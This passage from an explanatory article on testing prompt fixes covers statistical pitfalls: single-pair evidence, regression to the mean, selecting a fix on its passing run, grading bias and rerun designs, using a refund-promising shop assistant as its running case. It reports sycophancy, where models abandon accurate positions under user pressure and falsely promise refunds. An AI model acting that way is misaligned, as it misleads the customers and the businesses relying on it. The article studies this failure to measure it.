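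A more skeptical tester could assign a probability of 1/2 to the sentence having no effect and keep the uniform priors for the other half. If the sentence has no effect, the probability of fail/pass, averaged over all values of *p*, is 1/6. If the two rates are unrelated, it is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. After a fail/pass result, the probability that the sentence has no effect falls from 50% to 40%, and the probability that it raises the failure rate falls from 25% to 10%. The probability that it lowers the failure rate rises from 25% to 50%, compared with 83% (5/6) under the uniform priors alone.

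With a single pair, the answer depends mainly on what the tester believed beforehand. For example, one could reasonably object that the skeptical priors are too harsh. Both sets of priors treat help and harm as equally likely at the start, but the tester wrote the sentence to forbid this exact failure, so it seems more likely to help. This objection relies on general knowledge about instructions rather than on the rerun.

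Both calculations also assume that the baseline failure came from a fresh run. If the tester chose an old conversation because it had failed, that failure is weaker evidence about the baseline rate. If it provides no evidence at all, the uniform priors give 2/3 instead of 5/6.

### The other three outcomes

Two fresh runs could also have had any of the other three outcomes. For the refund conversation, which has a baseline failure rate of 40%, the probabilities are as follows.

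| Result without and with the sentence | If the sentence is useless | If it cuts the rate to 10% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail/pass | 24% | 36% | 1.5 |
| Fail/fail | 16% | 4% | 0.25 |
| Pass/pass | 36% | 54% | 1.5 |
| Pass/fail | 24% | 6% | 0.25 |

If the sentence works, the most likely result is pass/pass, because the old prompt also passes more often than it fails. When the baseline failure rate is known, pass/pass supports the sentence exactly as much as fail/pass does, since only the run with the sentence gives information about its effect. When the baseline is unknown, the first pass makes a low failure rate more plausible, leaving the sentence less to improve. Under uniform priors, the probability that the sentence lowers the failure rate then stays at 50%.

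If both runs fail, that is 4 to 1 evidence against a fix that cuts the failure rate from 40% to 10%, but only weak evidence against a more modest fix. For a cut from 90% to 50%, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, which is less than 2 to 1 against.

A sentence with no effect would produce pass/fail in 24% of pairs, but an instruction can also do harm. In *SWAY* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy), telling a model not to be sycophantic sometimes had the opposite effect, making a Llama model agree with users more. Two Claude models overcorrected and disagreed with users more than they did without the instruction. Under uniform priors, pass/fail gives a probability of 5/6 that the sentence raised the failure rate, just as fail/pass gives a probability of 5/6 that it lowered the rate.

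### An instruction that removed some failures

Many fixes reduce a failure without eliminating it. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for sycophancy in conversations of five user messages and five replies. Another language model played the user, following a plan but adapting to each reply, and a third judged the transcripts. The most common failure resembled the refund case. A model took a well-supported position and gave it up because the user insisted.

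The researchers ran each model through about 390 scenarios, once with a baseline system prompt and once with a prompt that told the model to prioritize accuracy. The accuracy prompt reduced every model's failure rate, but none to zero. Here are three of the models, with what the formulas above would give for a single conversation with each model's average failure rates.

| Model | Failed without the accuracy prompt | Failed with it | Chance of fail/pass at these rates | Likelihood ratio |
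|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 60% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7% | 22.3% | 46% | 1.9 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 27% | 1.3 |

In such a conversation with Kimi K3, 46% of pairs would show a failure without the prompt and a pass with it, which looks like a complete fix, but the model would still fail more than one time in five with the prompt. The accuracy prompt removed a larger share of GPT-6-Astra's failures, almost nine in ten, but a single fail/pass pair would be weaker evidence that the prompt worked, because GPT-6-Astra usually passed without it.

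These percentages are averages over many scenarios, and a real scenario may fail far more or less often than the average. However much the scenarios vary, the counts give a minimum for how often a failure in this set was paired with a pass. Kimi K3 failed 233 of the 390 scenarios without the accuracy prompt and 87 with it. Even if all 87 were among the original 233, the other 146 must have gone from fail to pass. A tester who picked one of the 233 failures at random would therefore have had at least a 63% chance of finding a pass in the matching run with the accuracy prompt. For GPT-6-Astra, the figure is at least 89%.

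Chance could have produced some of those changes. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore ran 100 of the sycophancy scenarios three times with the baseline prompt on each of three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash. Depending on the model, only 49% to 62% of the scenarios received the same verdict all three times. For a scenario with failure rate *p*, the probability of three identical verdicts is

*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³ = 1 − 3*p*(1 − *p*)

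The average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the scenarios is therefore a third of the share that changed verdict, or between 13% and 17%. A useless fix would have produced a fail and then a pass at that same rate in a scenario picked at random. Some of the variation came from the simulated user, whose wording changed each time, so a tester who resends fixed messages might see less variation.

The accuracy prompt cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate by 57 percentage points, so at least 57% of scenarios went from fail to pass. At most 64% did, because only 64% failed without the prompt. Dividing these figures by 13% to 17% gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 3 to 5 for one random scenario. That is higher than the 2.6 in the table because some scenarios fail nearly every time and others hardly ever, so chance alone changes fewer verdicts than the average rate would suggest. A tester who began with even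 odds between this effect and no effect would put the probability of the effect at about 77% to 84% after one fail/pass.

The researchers had hundreds of pairs and compared the two prompts with an exact McNemar test, which for pass/fail results is the same as a two-sided sign test on the pairs whose verdicts differed. Chance changes verdicts in both directions, but with the accuracy prompt, far more verdicts changed from fail to pass than from pass to fail. The p-value for Kimi K3 was below 10⁻²⁸, but the same test on any single scenario would have given a p-value of 1.

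## How choosing the case, the fix and the verdict biases the comparison

The odds of a fail/pass pair hold only if testers choose which runs to count without regard to the results. In practice, testers examine a conversation because it failed, keep a sentence in the prompt because the rerun passed, and often decide what counts as a failure while reading the replies. Each of these choices can make a useless fix look effective, even if the tester is honest and changes nothing else between the runs.

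### Picking a conversation because it failed

The tester noticed the refund conversation because it went wrong. It may fail often, or it may usually pass and have failed this time by chance.

Suppose the failure rates of the shop's conversations follow a Beta(1,4) distribution, so most conversations seldom fail and a few fail often. The mean of a Beta distribution is its first number divided by the sum of both, so the average failure rate is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. Each observed failure adds 1 to the first number, and each pass adds 1 to the second. After one observed failure, a conversation's failure rate therefore follows Beta(2,4), with a mean of 2 ÷ 6, or one third. If the tester reruns that conversation without any fix, it has a two-in-three chance of passing.

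If the shop ran 1,000 such conversations once each, about 200 would fail. If it reran them all with the same prompt, about 133 of those 200 would pass, but about 133 of the 800 that passed the first time would fail. The total would again be about 200, so the assistant would be no better. A tester who reran only the failures would see the 133 new passes but none of the 133 new failures.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. After an extreme result, the next one tends to be closer to the average. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed over a century ago that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. *The need to control for regression to the mean* explains that people seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so they are likely to feel better afterwards even if the treatment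 does nothing. Medical trials include a placebo group partly to account for this improvement.

The size of the regression to the mean depends on how much luck affected the first result. If the mean failure rate is still 20% but nearly every conversation either almost always fails or almost always passes, as in a Beta(0.1,0.4) distribution, one failure raises the expected rate to 73%, and an unchanged rerun passes only 27% of the time. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports even less variation in repeated runs at temperature 0 on tasks where models had to call software tools, with only 0.7% to 2.7% of the items ever changing result. When results vary that little between runs, there is hardly any regression to the mean.

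### Why every fresh pair has to count

A fresh baseline run removes this bias because both arms then regress toward the mean by the same amount. For example, the tester could rerun each of the 200 failed conversations once with the old prompt and once with a useless sentence added.

| Baseline run | Run with the useless sentence | Expected number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | 38 |
| Fail | Fail | 29 |
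| Pass | Pass | 95 |
| Pass | Fail | 38 |

Each arm fails about 67 times, and the 38 apparent cures cancel out the 38 apparent relapses. The tester correctly finds no effect.

Dropping the 133 pairs whose baseline passed, because they had no failure to fix, makes the useless sentence look effective. In the remaining 67 pairs, the baseline failed every time and the run with the sentence failed only 29 times (43%), an apparent drop of 57 percentage points. Medical researchers make the same mistake when they enrol only patients whose symptom score exceeds a threshold and then measure improvement from that score. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* calls this truncated patient selection.

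A tester may have good reason to concentrate on conversations that fail often, since they offer the most to fix. The tester can do this by selecting conversations with some runs and measuring the fix with others. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a study that kept a family of test problems only if models had failed most of its trial items, and then evaluated the models on new items from the same families. The researchers add that their results hold only for the five families they kept, because new items don't undo that selection. The shop could likewise run a conversation five times, keep it if at least three runs fail, and then use only new runs in both arms of the comparison.

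### Keeping the sentence that passed

If the first sentence doesn't work, most testers write another. Suppose a conversation fails 70% of the time and the tester tries useless sentences on it, running each one once. The first has a 30% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of five passes is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

and with ten sentences it is 97%. A tester who stops at the first pass will need just over three attempts on average, and will then keep a sentence with which the assistant still fails seven times in ten.

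Searching works better if one of the candidates is good. Suppose one of the five sentences cuts the failure rate to 10% and the other four do nothing. If the tester tries them in random order and stops at the first pass, the winner is the good sentence about 51% of the time, compared with 20% for picking one at random. But the tester still keeps a useless sentence almost half the time, and can't tell from its one pass that it is useless.

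Testing each candidate on more cases reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds and keep a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of questions. They then tested the final instruction on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on the unused ones. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The "winner's curse" is that the winner of a noisy contest usually owes part of the winning score to luck.

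The gap was especially misleading when the starting instruction was already good. On one task, sorting questions by type, the 16-question runs showed an average gain of 12.5 points, while accuracy on unused questions fell by 2.2 points. On another, sorting bank customers' queries, they showed a gain of 14.1 points, while accuracy on unused queries didn't change. The shop's tester selects on only one conversation.

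### Prompt-hacking

Scientists face a similar problem with p-hacking, which means trying different analyses of the same data until one gives a statistically significant result and reporting only that one. In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) apply the idea to researchers who use language models to analyse data and keep adjusting the prompt until the output supports their hypothesis. They also coin the term PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". Their paper is an opinion piece and reports no experiment. They mainly advise against using language models for data analysis, but recommend that researchers who do use them register their prompts in advance and record how they arrived at the final prompt.

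Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much such adjustments could change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result, so the figure reflects the choice of model as well as the prompt. For errors that researchers would make by accident, prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation, far less than the task did.

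Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, found a similar spread in results across defensible choices. He tried 66 alternative set-ups for a published study that used a model in place of human survey respondents. The correlation between the model's pattern of answers and the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

The shop's tester is only partly like Kosch and Feger's researcher, who uses the prompt to measure something else, such as the tone of political speeches. Rewording that prompt doesn't change the speeches. The shop's prompt is part of the product, so a rewording that makes false promises rarer improves the product, however many attempts it took to find. The shop makes a mistake only if it treats the passing result it used to choose the sentence as proof of that improvement.

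### Deciding what counts as a failure

Suppose the fourth reply refuses the refund but offers store credit for the full price of the kettle. The tester's rule mentions only refunds, so the tester has to decide whether this is a failure. A tester who wrote the fix and hopes it works may well decide in the fix's favour.

Suppose the new sentence has no effect and, in both arms, 30% of runs clearly fail, 20% end with an offer of store credit and 50% clearly pass. If the tester counts the offer as a failure in the baseline arm ("it gave in again") and as a pass in the fixed arm ("at least it refused the refund"), the failure rates are 50% and 30%. The difference of 20 percentage points comes entirely from inconsistent grading. If the tester graded the offer the same way in both arms, whether as a pass or a failure, the difference would be zero.

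The rule therefore has to cover borderline replies before the runs begin, and the tester can read old conversations to find out what kinds occur. The rule should also specify which runs to repeat, because a tester who suspects a glitch and retries once whenever the fixed arm fails will make a 40% failure rate look like 16%. In the engineering study, the researchers retried calls that failed in transmission and otherwise counted the first reply they could score. They also changed one scoring choice after seeing 28 disagreements over how to classify replies, and they labelled the resulting analysis post hoc (chosen after the fact). A tester who meets an unforeseen kind of reply can do the same, then settle the rule and apply it to new runs.

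The choice of grader belongs in the plan too. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models graded the same conversations, and their average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.72. Changing the grader moved a score about as much as changing the model under test. If the tester grades the old failure and a more lenient colleague grades the rerun, the difference in their grading can look like an effect of the prompt fix.

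### Hiding the arm from the grader

In a blinded comparison, the grader doesn't know which arm a reply came from. Evidence from medicine suggests that blinding matters most where the outcome calls for judgement. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three studies, covering 83 trials, that compared blinded and unblinded assessment within the same trials. Their estimate implies that if blinded assessors found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 30%, unblinded assessors would find a cut of about 40%. They describe the effects of blinding overall as modest. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a larger exaggeration for subjective yes/no outcomes, but almost none in an analysis that pooled subjective and objective outcomes. Grading a vague reply about what a manager might do takes much more judgement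 than grading an explicit promise of a refund.

Language models used as graders can also be swayed by what they know about a text's history. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score the same 20 texts with and without a note saying that the text was a revision and giving its earlier score. That score was a random number, always below the level for acceptance. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw the note, and one model's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. A warning to disregard the note didn't reduce the effect on scores in the one case tested. A model told that the refund conversation failed last time might therefore mark the new reply too strictly, which would bias the comparison against the fix.

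*K-Bench* (2026), a test of models on scientific tasks, used thorough blinding. It gave the output folders coded names, deleted model names from the text and withheld the cost per token, which would have revealed the provider. The shop's tester only needs to remove the system prompt from the transcripts, label them with random codes, shuffle them and hand them to a colleague. A reply may still reveal which prompt produced it, for example by repeating the new sentence's phrase about a customer who "keeps insisting".

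The colleague still needs the 30-day rule and the delivery date. In some tests described in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the "blind" judge did not see the requirements the answer was supposed to meet. Such a judge could not tell that a politely worded 60-day promise was false.

### What the grader sees before the reply

Even a blinded grader may be influenced by the rest of the conversation. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this with role-playing chatbots in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*. They rewrote the chatbot's side of five long conversations in two versions, one vivid and specific, the other generic and repetitive, and kept the user's messages and the events the same. Four models then wrote the next reply at 20 points in each version, giving 400 pairs of replies. Replies that followed the vivid version were better on average.

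To measure how much the visible conversation affected the grading, the researchers kept both replies in each pair unchanged and swapped the conversations that came before them. A language model scored all four combinations of reply and conversation from 1 to 5.

| Conversation shown to the judge | Reply written after the generic version | Reply written after the vivid version |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid version | 3.85 | 4.64 |
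| Generic version | 4.30 | 4.50 |

The same weaker replies scored 0.45 points lower after the vivid conversation than after the generic one. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to contrast, since a dull reply looks worse after lively ones. The weaker replies may also have fit the vivid conversation less well, because both kinds of reply scored higher after the conversation they were written for. On average, showing the vivid conversation lowered scores by 0.16 points across both kinds of reply, while the weaker replies scored 0.49 points below the stronger ones.

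These were quality scores for role-play, and a yes/no question about a refund should be less prone to contrast effects. But the first three replies in the refund conversation may well differ between the arms, and a grader could see an offer of store credit as a collapse if it follows three firm refusals, but as more of the same if it follows three hesitant ones. The tester can limit this by showing the grader only the customer's messages and the reply being judged, with the earlier replies available if its meaning depends on them.

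### Searching freely and testing on fresh runs

People often find a fix that works by trying several prompts. In an experiment on one reasoning task in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), using a validation test to choose among five new prompts gave significantly better results than accepting new prompts unchecked, while applying the same test to a single new prompt did not. Some of Hu and Tang's runs that started from a one-sentence instruction gained 37 to 39 points on questions not used in the search. Those improvements were real, even though the scores used to choose among the rewrites were too high.

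The solution is to separate the search from the test. During the search, the tester can try any number of sentences, reread the failures and change the rule for borderline replies. Then the tester settles on one sentence, one rule and one grader, and counts only runs made after that point. In the example with one good sentence among five, ten fresh runs of the winner would produce about one failure if it is the good sentence and about seven if it is useless. A useless sentence would pass with three failures or fewer only about 1% of the time. If the winner does badly, the tester can resume the search, but the next candidate also needs fresh runs, and each further round is another chance for a useless sentence to pass by luck.

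Hu and Tang ran a similar check, scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the search had never used. The reported gain was then no longer exaggerated on average, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. A fresh test can therefore be unbiased and still too small to detect a modest improvement.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a stricter separation, in which researchers adjust their prompts on current models, publish the complete plan, and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which they could not have tried in secret. Across two tasks where the true answer was known, prompts that had produced a false finding on one model failed to reproduce it on the next in about 73% of cases. The shop needs to know whether its current assistant gives false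 refunds, so it can't wait for a new model, and it has no outside reader to convince. Fresh runs are enough for its decision if the tester counts all of them, including the failures.

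## What else changes when a fix is put into a conversation

The two arms can differ in more than the added sentence, even if a tester counts every fresh run and grades them all by the same rule. The shop's sentence can change the first reply, and by the fourth turn the arms may share little except the customer's messages. Adding the fix later, such as in a message after the failure, also changes other things.

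### Three ways to rerun a conversation

The shop's tester used a fixed-turn replay, which resends the original user messages unchanged while the model writes new replies. The tester could instead have used a frozen prefix, which keeps the whole earlier conversation, including the model's replies, and regenerates only the reply under test. A third option is to have a person (a live user) or another language model (a simulated user) play the customer and respond to whatever the model writes. A simulated user is given instructions about the customer's situation and aims.

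| Type of rerun | What stays the same | What can vary | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-turn replay | The customer's messages and their order | All of the model's replies | With the fix in place from the start, does the model still fail on these messages? |
| Frozen prefix | Every message and reply before the turn under test | Only the reply under test | Does the fix change what the model writes at this point in this conversation? |
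| Live or simulated user | The customer's situation and aim | The customer's wording, the number of messages and all of the model's replies | Does the fix hold when the customer can respond to it? |

Suppose the customer's fourth message began with "Stop sending me to the manufacturer." In the original conversation, the customer was answering the third reply, which had suggested the manufacturer's guarantee. In a fixed-turn replay with the new sentence, the third reply might only restate the 30-day limit. The customer would then be objecting to something the model never wrote, which no real customer would do. The model might apologize for the suggestion, and that could make the false promise more likely, because the promise in the original conversation began with an apology. The odd message could also make a refusal more likely.

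These mismatches can also occur without the fix, because replies vary between runs of the old prompt. A fresh baseline replay is therefore a fairer comparison than the original conversation, in which every message fitted. But if the fix changes the earlier replies a lot, the fixed arm will still contain more mismatches than the baseline.

With a frozen prefix, the tester copies the customer's four messages and the model's first three replies, adds the new sentence to the system prompt, and generates only the fourth reply. The customer's objections then fit the replies they respond to. However, the model wrote those three replies without the new sentence and might not have written them with it.

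The saved replies also come from a conversation that failed, and they may have contributed to the failure. Suppose half of all conversations under the old prompt have three firm replies, after which the fourth reply fails 20% of the time. The other half contain a hedge such as "normally 30 days", after which the fourth reply fails 60% of the time. The average failure rate is 40%, but 75% of the failed conversations contain the hedge. If the tester freezes the first three replies from one of those failures and regenerates the fourth without the fix, it will fail 50% of the time on average. Comparing this frozen baseline with a fixed-turn replay that includes the fix would overstate the fix's effect by 10 percentage points.

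A simulated customer gets the facts (a kettle that arrived 45 days ago, a belief that the limit is 60 days) and an aim (a refund), but no script. If the new sentence makes the second reply firmer, this customer may claim that a manager has approved the return instead of mentioning the friend's refund. The customer may also give up after two messages, and the run then passes because nobody pressed the model a fourth time. The tester should decide beforehand how long the customer will keep insisting.

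### How saved messages compare with a simulated user

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches by testing whether models keep track of a user's changing requirements. On the same 200 cases, models passed 36.5% when a simulated user reacted to their replies, 35.0% when the user messages came from an earlier conversation, and 32.5% when they received a complete saved conversation and wrote only the last reply. The first two results differ by three cases, which could easily be chance. The pass rate rose to 43.5% when the user disclosed the planned information through fixed templates. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the templates, which stated every fact more explicitly than the simulated user did.

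Although the averages are similar, saved messages can change individual results. Chen and colleagues took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed with the simulated user. They gave the failing model the user messages from the passing model's conversation, and 45.8% of its failures became passes. When they gave the passing model the failing model's user messages, 54.2% of its passes became failures. The figures rose to 62.5% and 60.4% when they transferred the whole conversation, including the other model's replies. When models reused their own conversations, only 3.6% of verdicts changed with saved user messages, and none changed with the whole conversation.

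The researchers chose pairs with opposite verdicts, which made it easier for the transfers to change results. Still, the low figures for models' own conversations suggest that a user's messages depend heavily on the replies that prompted them. The shop reruns the same model with one extra sentence, which is more like a model reusing its own conversation than a swap between models. Completely rewriting the system prompt could change every reply, and the old customer messages might then fit as badly as messages written to another model.

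Simulated users make mistakes too. Chen and colleagues checked by hand whether the simulated user made the final request at the right point, disclosed the key facts and avoided giving away the answer. A model that received the whole scenario and improvised did all three in only 3 of 40 conversations, compared with 14 when it had instructions written in advance for each turn and 35 for the researchers' own simulator. After each reply, their simulator uses a language model to note what the assistant did, applies fixed rules to choose the user's next move, such as correcting a mistake or supplying a missing fact, and then uses a language model to word it.

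If an improvising refund customer writes "I see, 30 days then" in the second message, the model would pass without facing the pressure that caused the failure. So the tester needs to read the customer's messages as well as the assistant's replies, and specify in the grading rule, in advance, which faulty conversations to exclude.

### The failing turn and the replies before it

The new sentence can lower the failure rate in two ways. It can directly prompt the model to refuse at the fourth turn. It can also make the earlier replies firmer, which makes a refusal at the fourth turn more likely even without that direct effect.

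Suppose the first three replies never promise a refund, so only the fourth can fail. The invented failure rates below depend on whether the sentence was in the prompt for the first three replies and whether it is there for the fourth.

| | First three replies written without the sentence | First three replies written with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth reply written without the sentence | 40% | 20% |
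| Fourth reply written with the sentence | 25% | 10% |

The total effect is 40% − 10% = 30 percentage points, and the tester can split it into two steps:

total effect = (40% − 25%) + (25% − 10%) = 15 + 15 points

Adding the sentence at the fourth turn alone lowers the rate by 15 points, and letting it change the earlier replies as well lowers it by another 15. If the tester changes the earlier replies first, that change accounts for 20 points (40% − 20%), and adding the sentence at the fourth turn accounts for only 10 (20% − 10%). The split depends on the order because the sentence at the fourth turn has less left to prevent when the earlier replies are already firm.

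The decision to keep the sentence should rest on the total effect, because real customers will get the altered early replies too. The split helps the tester predict which other conversations will benefit. If most of the improvement comes from firmer early replies, a customer who demands the refund in the first message may see little of it.

### How a model's own replies affect later ones

Evidence that earlier replies matter comes mainly from tasks where the user supplies information bit by bit. For *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took about 100 instructions for each of six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying a database or solving a school maths problem, and cut each into pieces. They gave fifteen models each instruction in full, as a list of all the pieces in one message, and through a simulated user who revealed at most one piece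 per message. They ran each combination ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations in all.

When models received the pieces of the instruction together as a list, they scored on average 95.1% of what they scored with the original instruction, so splitting it did little harm in itself. Scores fell by 39% on average when the models received one piece per message, even though they could make several attempts and the researchers counted the best one.

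Laban and colleagues found signs that the models relied too much on their own early answers. In the coding and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 points out of 100 when their first attempt at a solution came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is only an association, since models may also answer too early on tasks they misunderstand for other reasons. In several tasks, later attempts also grew longer, which the researchers attribute to models keeping assumptions from earlier ones.

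Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of earlier replies directly in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using the same tasks and five models at temperature 0. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and regenerated only the last reply. This design is a frozen prefix with edited replies. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.550 to 0.577.

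The small average gain was the net result of large changes in both directions. Among tasks with a right or wrong result, 303 of 595 failures (51%) became successes, and 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) became failures. A tester who reran only the failures would have seen a change that contained no instruction appear to fix about half of them. The effect also varied by task and model. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required function calls but fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, and one model, DeepSeek V3.2, had its overall score fall by 0.149.

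Replacing whole replies with one word also shortens the input, which could have caused the improvement. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In the 264 conversations where they compared the two versions, scores rose by 0.069 with the single word and by 0.068 with the longer filler, so the shorter input alone does not explain the gain. The filler still differs from a normal reply in other ways, because long runs of one repeated word are unusual text.

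In a further experiment, the researchers replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite its later replies, keeping the user's messages the same. They chose 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction. Of the 157 with a right or wrong result, 48% had at least one reply whose replacement turned the failure into a success.

That figure comes from trying about six replacements per conversation, so it has the same problem as trying six sentences and keeping the one that passes. When Li and colleagues ran 60 of their strongest replacements two more times, 17 did not have the same kind of effect in all three runs. On average, replacing a reply helped in 31.5% of positions, hurt in 10.8% and made no difference in the rest. The effect hardly depended on how close the reply was to the end of the conversation, so in the refund conversation, a careless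 phrase in the first reply could do as much damage as one in the third.

Earlier replies can also help the model. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested models on Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. In an additional experiment, they gave 17 models the same user messages with three different histories. One history contained the model's own earlier replies, and the "full-fixed" history contained replies written by GPT-5.5. In the "user-only" history, the researchers removed the content of the replies. The table gives average scores out of 100.

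| Task | Model's own replies | Full-fixed | User-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember a detail the user mentioned in passing | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Use the latest of several revised values | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Withhold an action until a formal condition is met | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

In one task of the first kind, the user mentions a cat and dozens of turns later asks for flower recommendations. Ye and colleagues explain that a good early reply turns such a remark into an explicit condition, for example that the plants must be safe for pets. Without those replies, the models lost the benefit. In tasks with revised values, the models' own summaries often repeated outdated figures, so removing those summaries helped almost as much as using GPT-5.5's replies.

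The last kind of task most resembles the refund conversation. The user explains when an action is allowed, then presses for it before the condition is met. On average, the source of the earlier replies made almost no difference to scores on this task, which suggests that clearing the old replies might not have prevented the shop's false promise. But this was a single run with one model as judge, and individual models' scores changed more than the average did. When the earlier replies came from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 67.4 to 55.6, and Kimi K2.6 without extended reasoning rose from 52.2 to 60.2. Some of these changes may be due to chance.

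### A fresh start

Suppose a tester asks again in the chat that failed, gets the 60-day promise a second time, then adds the sentence to the system prompt and opens a new chat, where the assistant refuses. The new chat contains the added sentence, but it also lacks the two false promises, and either difference could explain the pass.

Two of Laban and colleagues' conditions indicate how much a fresh start can help. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the complete list of pieces in a new chat. It scored 76.6 when it received the list at the end of a conversation that had revealed the pieces one at a time, even though the earlier turns had given it extra chances to succeed. GPT-4o-mini's scores were 84.4 and 66.5. The researchers advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one with all their requirements in one message.

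Chen and colleagues took 320 cases that models had consistently failed over several turns and put the user's facts and final request into one message. Half became consistent passes. The share was 81.2% where the model had to keep track of changing constraints, but only 1.6% where it had to question a plan already under way. The single message removed the model's earlier replies but also brought scattered facts together, so the improvement wasn't due to the fresh start alone. It also made models fail some cases they had consistently passed. The share of those cases that still passed ranged from 13.6% to 92%, depending on the category.

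The refund customer stated the important facts at the start and then added pressure, so collecting information in one place helps the shop less. In the tester's comparison, the new chat also had no earlier false promise to remove, because the first one appeared in the original fourth reply. At most, the new chat replaced three correct replies with three others. Running a new chat without the sentence shows how much that replacement matters.

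### A correction after the failure

A tester can also add the fix to the failed chat by typing, "That was wrong. Never agree to a refund after 30 days. Please answer again." The false promise is then still in the model's input, and it may make the model more likely to repeat the promise, as the evidence about early answers suggests. But the tester has also told the model that its last answer was wrong, which leaves only one other answer if the question is whether the customer gets a refund.

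A pass after a correction shows that the model can change its answer when someone points out the mistake. It is weak evidence that the same sentence in the system prompt would prevent the mistake, because the next customer's chat won't contain a hint that an answer was wrong.

The correction also adds a turn, which gives the model another attempt. If that attempt were independent of the first, it would pass 60% of the time without any new instruction. The real rate could be higher or lower, since the model can see its first answer. The tester can find out by asking the model to answer again without stating the rule or calling the answer wrong.

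### The position of the instruction

In the refund example, four customer messages and three replies come between the sentence in the system prompt and the fourth reply. When the sentence is given as a correction instead, it comes right before the new answer, so a sentence developed as a correction may work less well once a tester moves it to the system prompt.

Laban and colleagues found some evidence that a message's position in a conversation matters. In one of their tasks, the user supplied documents over as many as eight messages, and the model updated a summary after each one. In the eighth summary, 20% of the citations were to documents from the last message and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to documents from the second and third. But citing a document is different from obeying an instruction, and the researchers didn't place the same instruction at different points.

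One experiment tested a single prompt-based fix, a sentence at the end of the system prompt telling GPT-4o that the user might not provide all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification. The average score on four tasks rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. The coding score rose from 61.3 to 68.0, while the score for function calls fell from 65.0 to 59.0. The experiment leaves open whether the sentence would have worked better if placed just before each reply.

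If the shop's software can add text before every reply, the shop could repeat the refund rule each time as a reminder. That would be a different fix from putting the same sentence in the system prompt, so the tester would have to test it in that form.

### A recap that repeats the facts

Testers often combine a rule with a summary, as in "The kettle arrived 45 days ago. The refund period is 30 days. Never agree to a refund after 30 days, even if the customer keeps insisting." The first two sentences repeat information already in the system prompt or the conversation, and repeating it may be enough to change the answer without the new rule.

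Laban and colleagues tried two kinds of repetition, Recap and Snowball, in conversations that revealed the instruction one piece at a time. In Recap, an extra final message listed all the pieces. In Snowball, each message repeated all the earlier pieces and added a new one. The scores are averages for four tasks.

| Model | Full instruction at once | One piece per message | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
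| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |

Recap recovered about half of the performance GPT-4o lost compared with the full instruction, and Snowball about a fifth. But Recap also added a turn, which gave the model another attempt. The first version of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes the extra message only as a restatement of the pieces. The 2026 version adds that the message told the model its earlier solutions were incorrect. Recap's improvement therefore combines the effects of a summary, a correction and a further attempt. Snowball added no extra turn at the end, so its smaller gain is better evidence for the effect of repetition alone.

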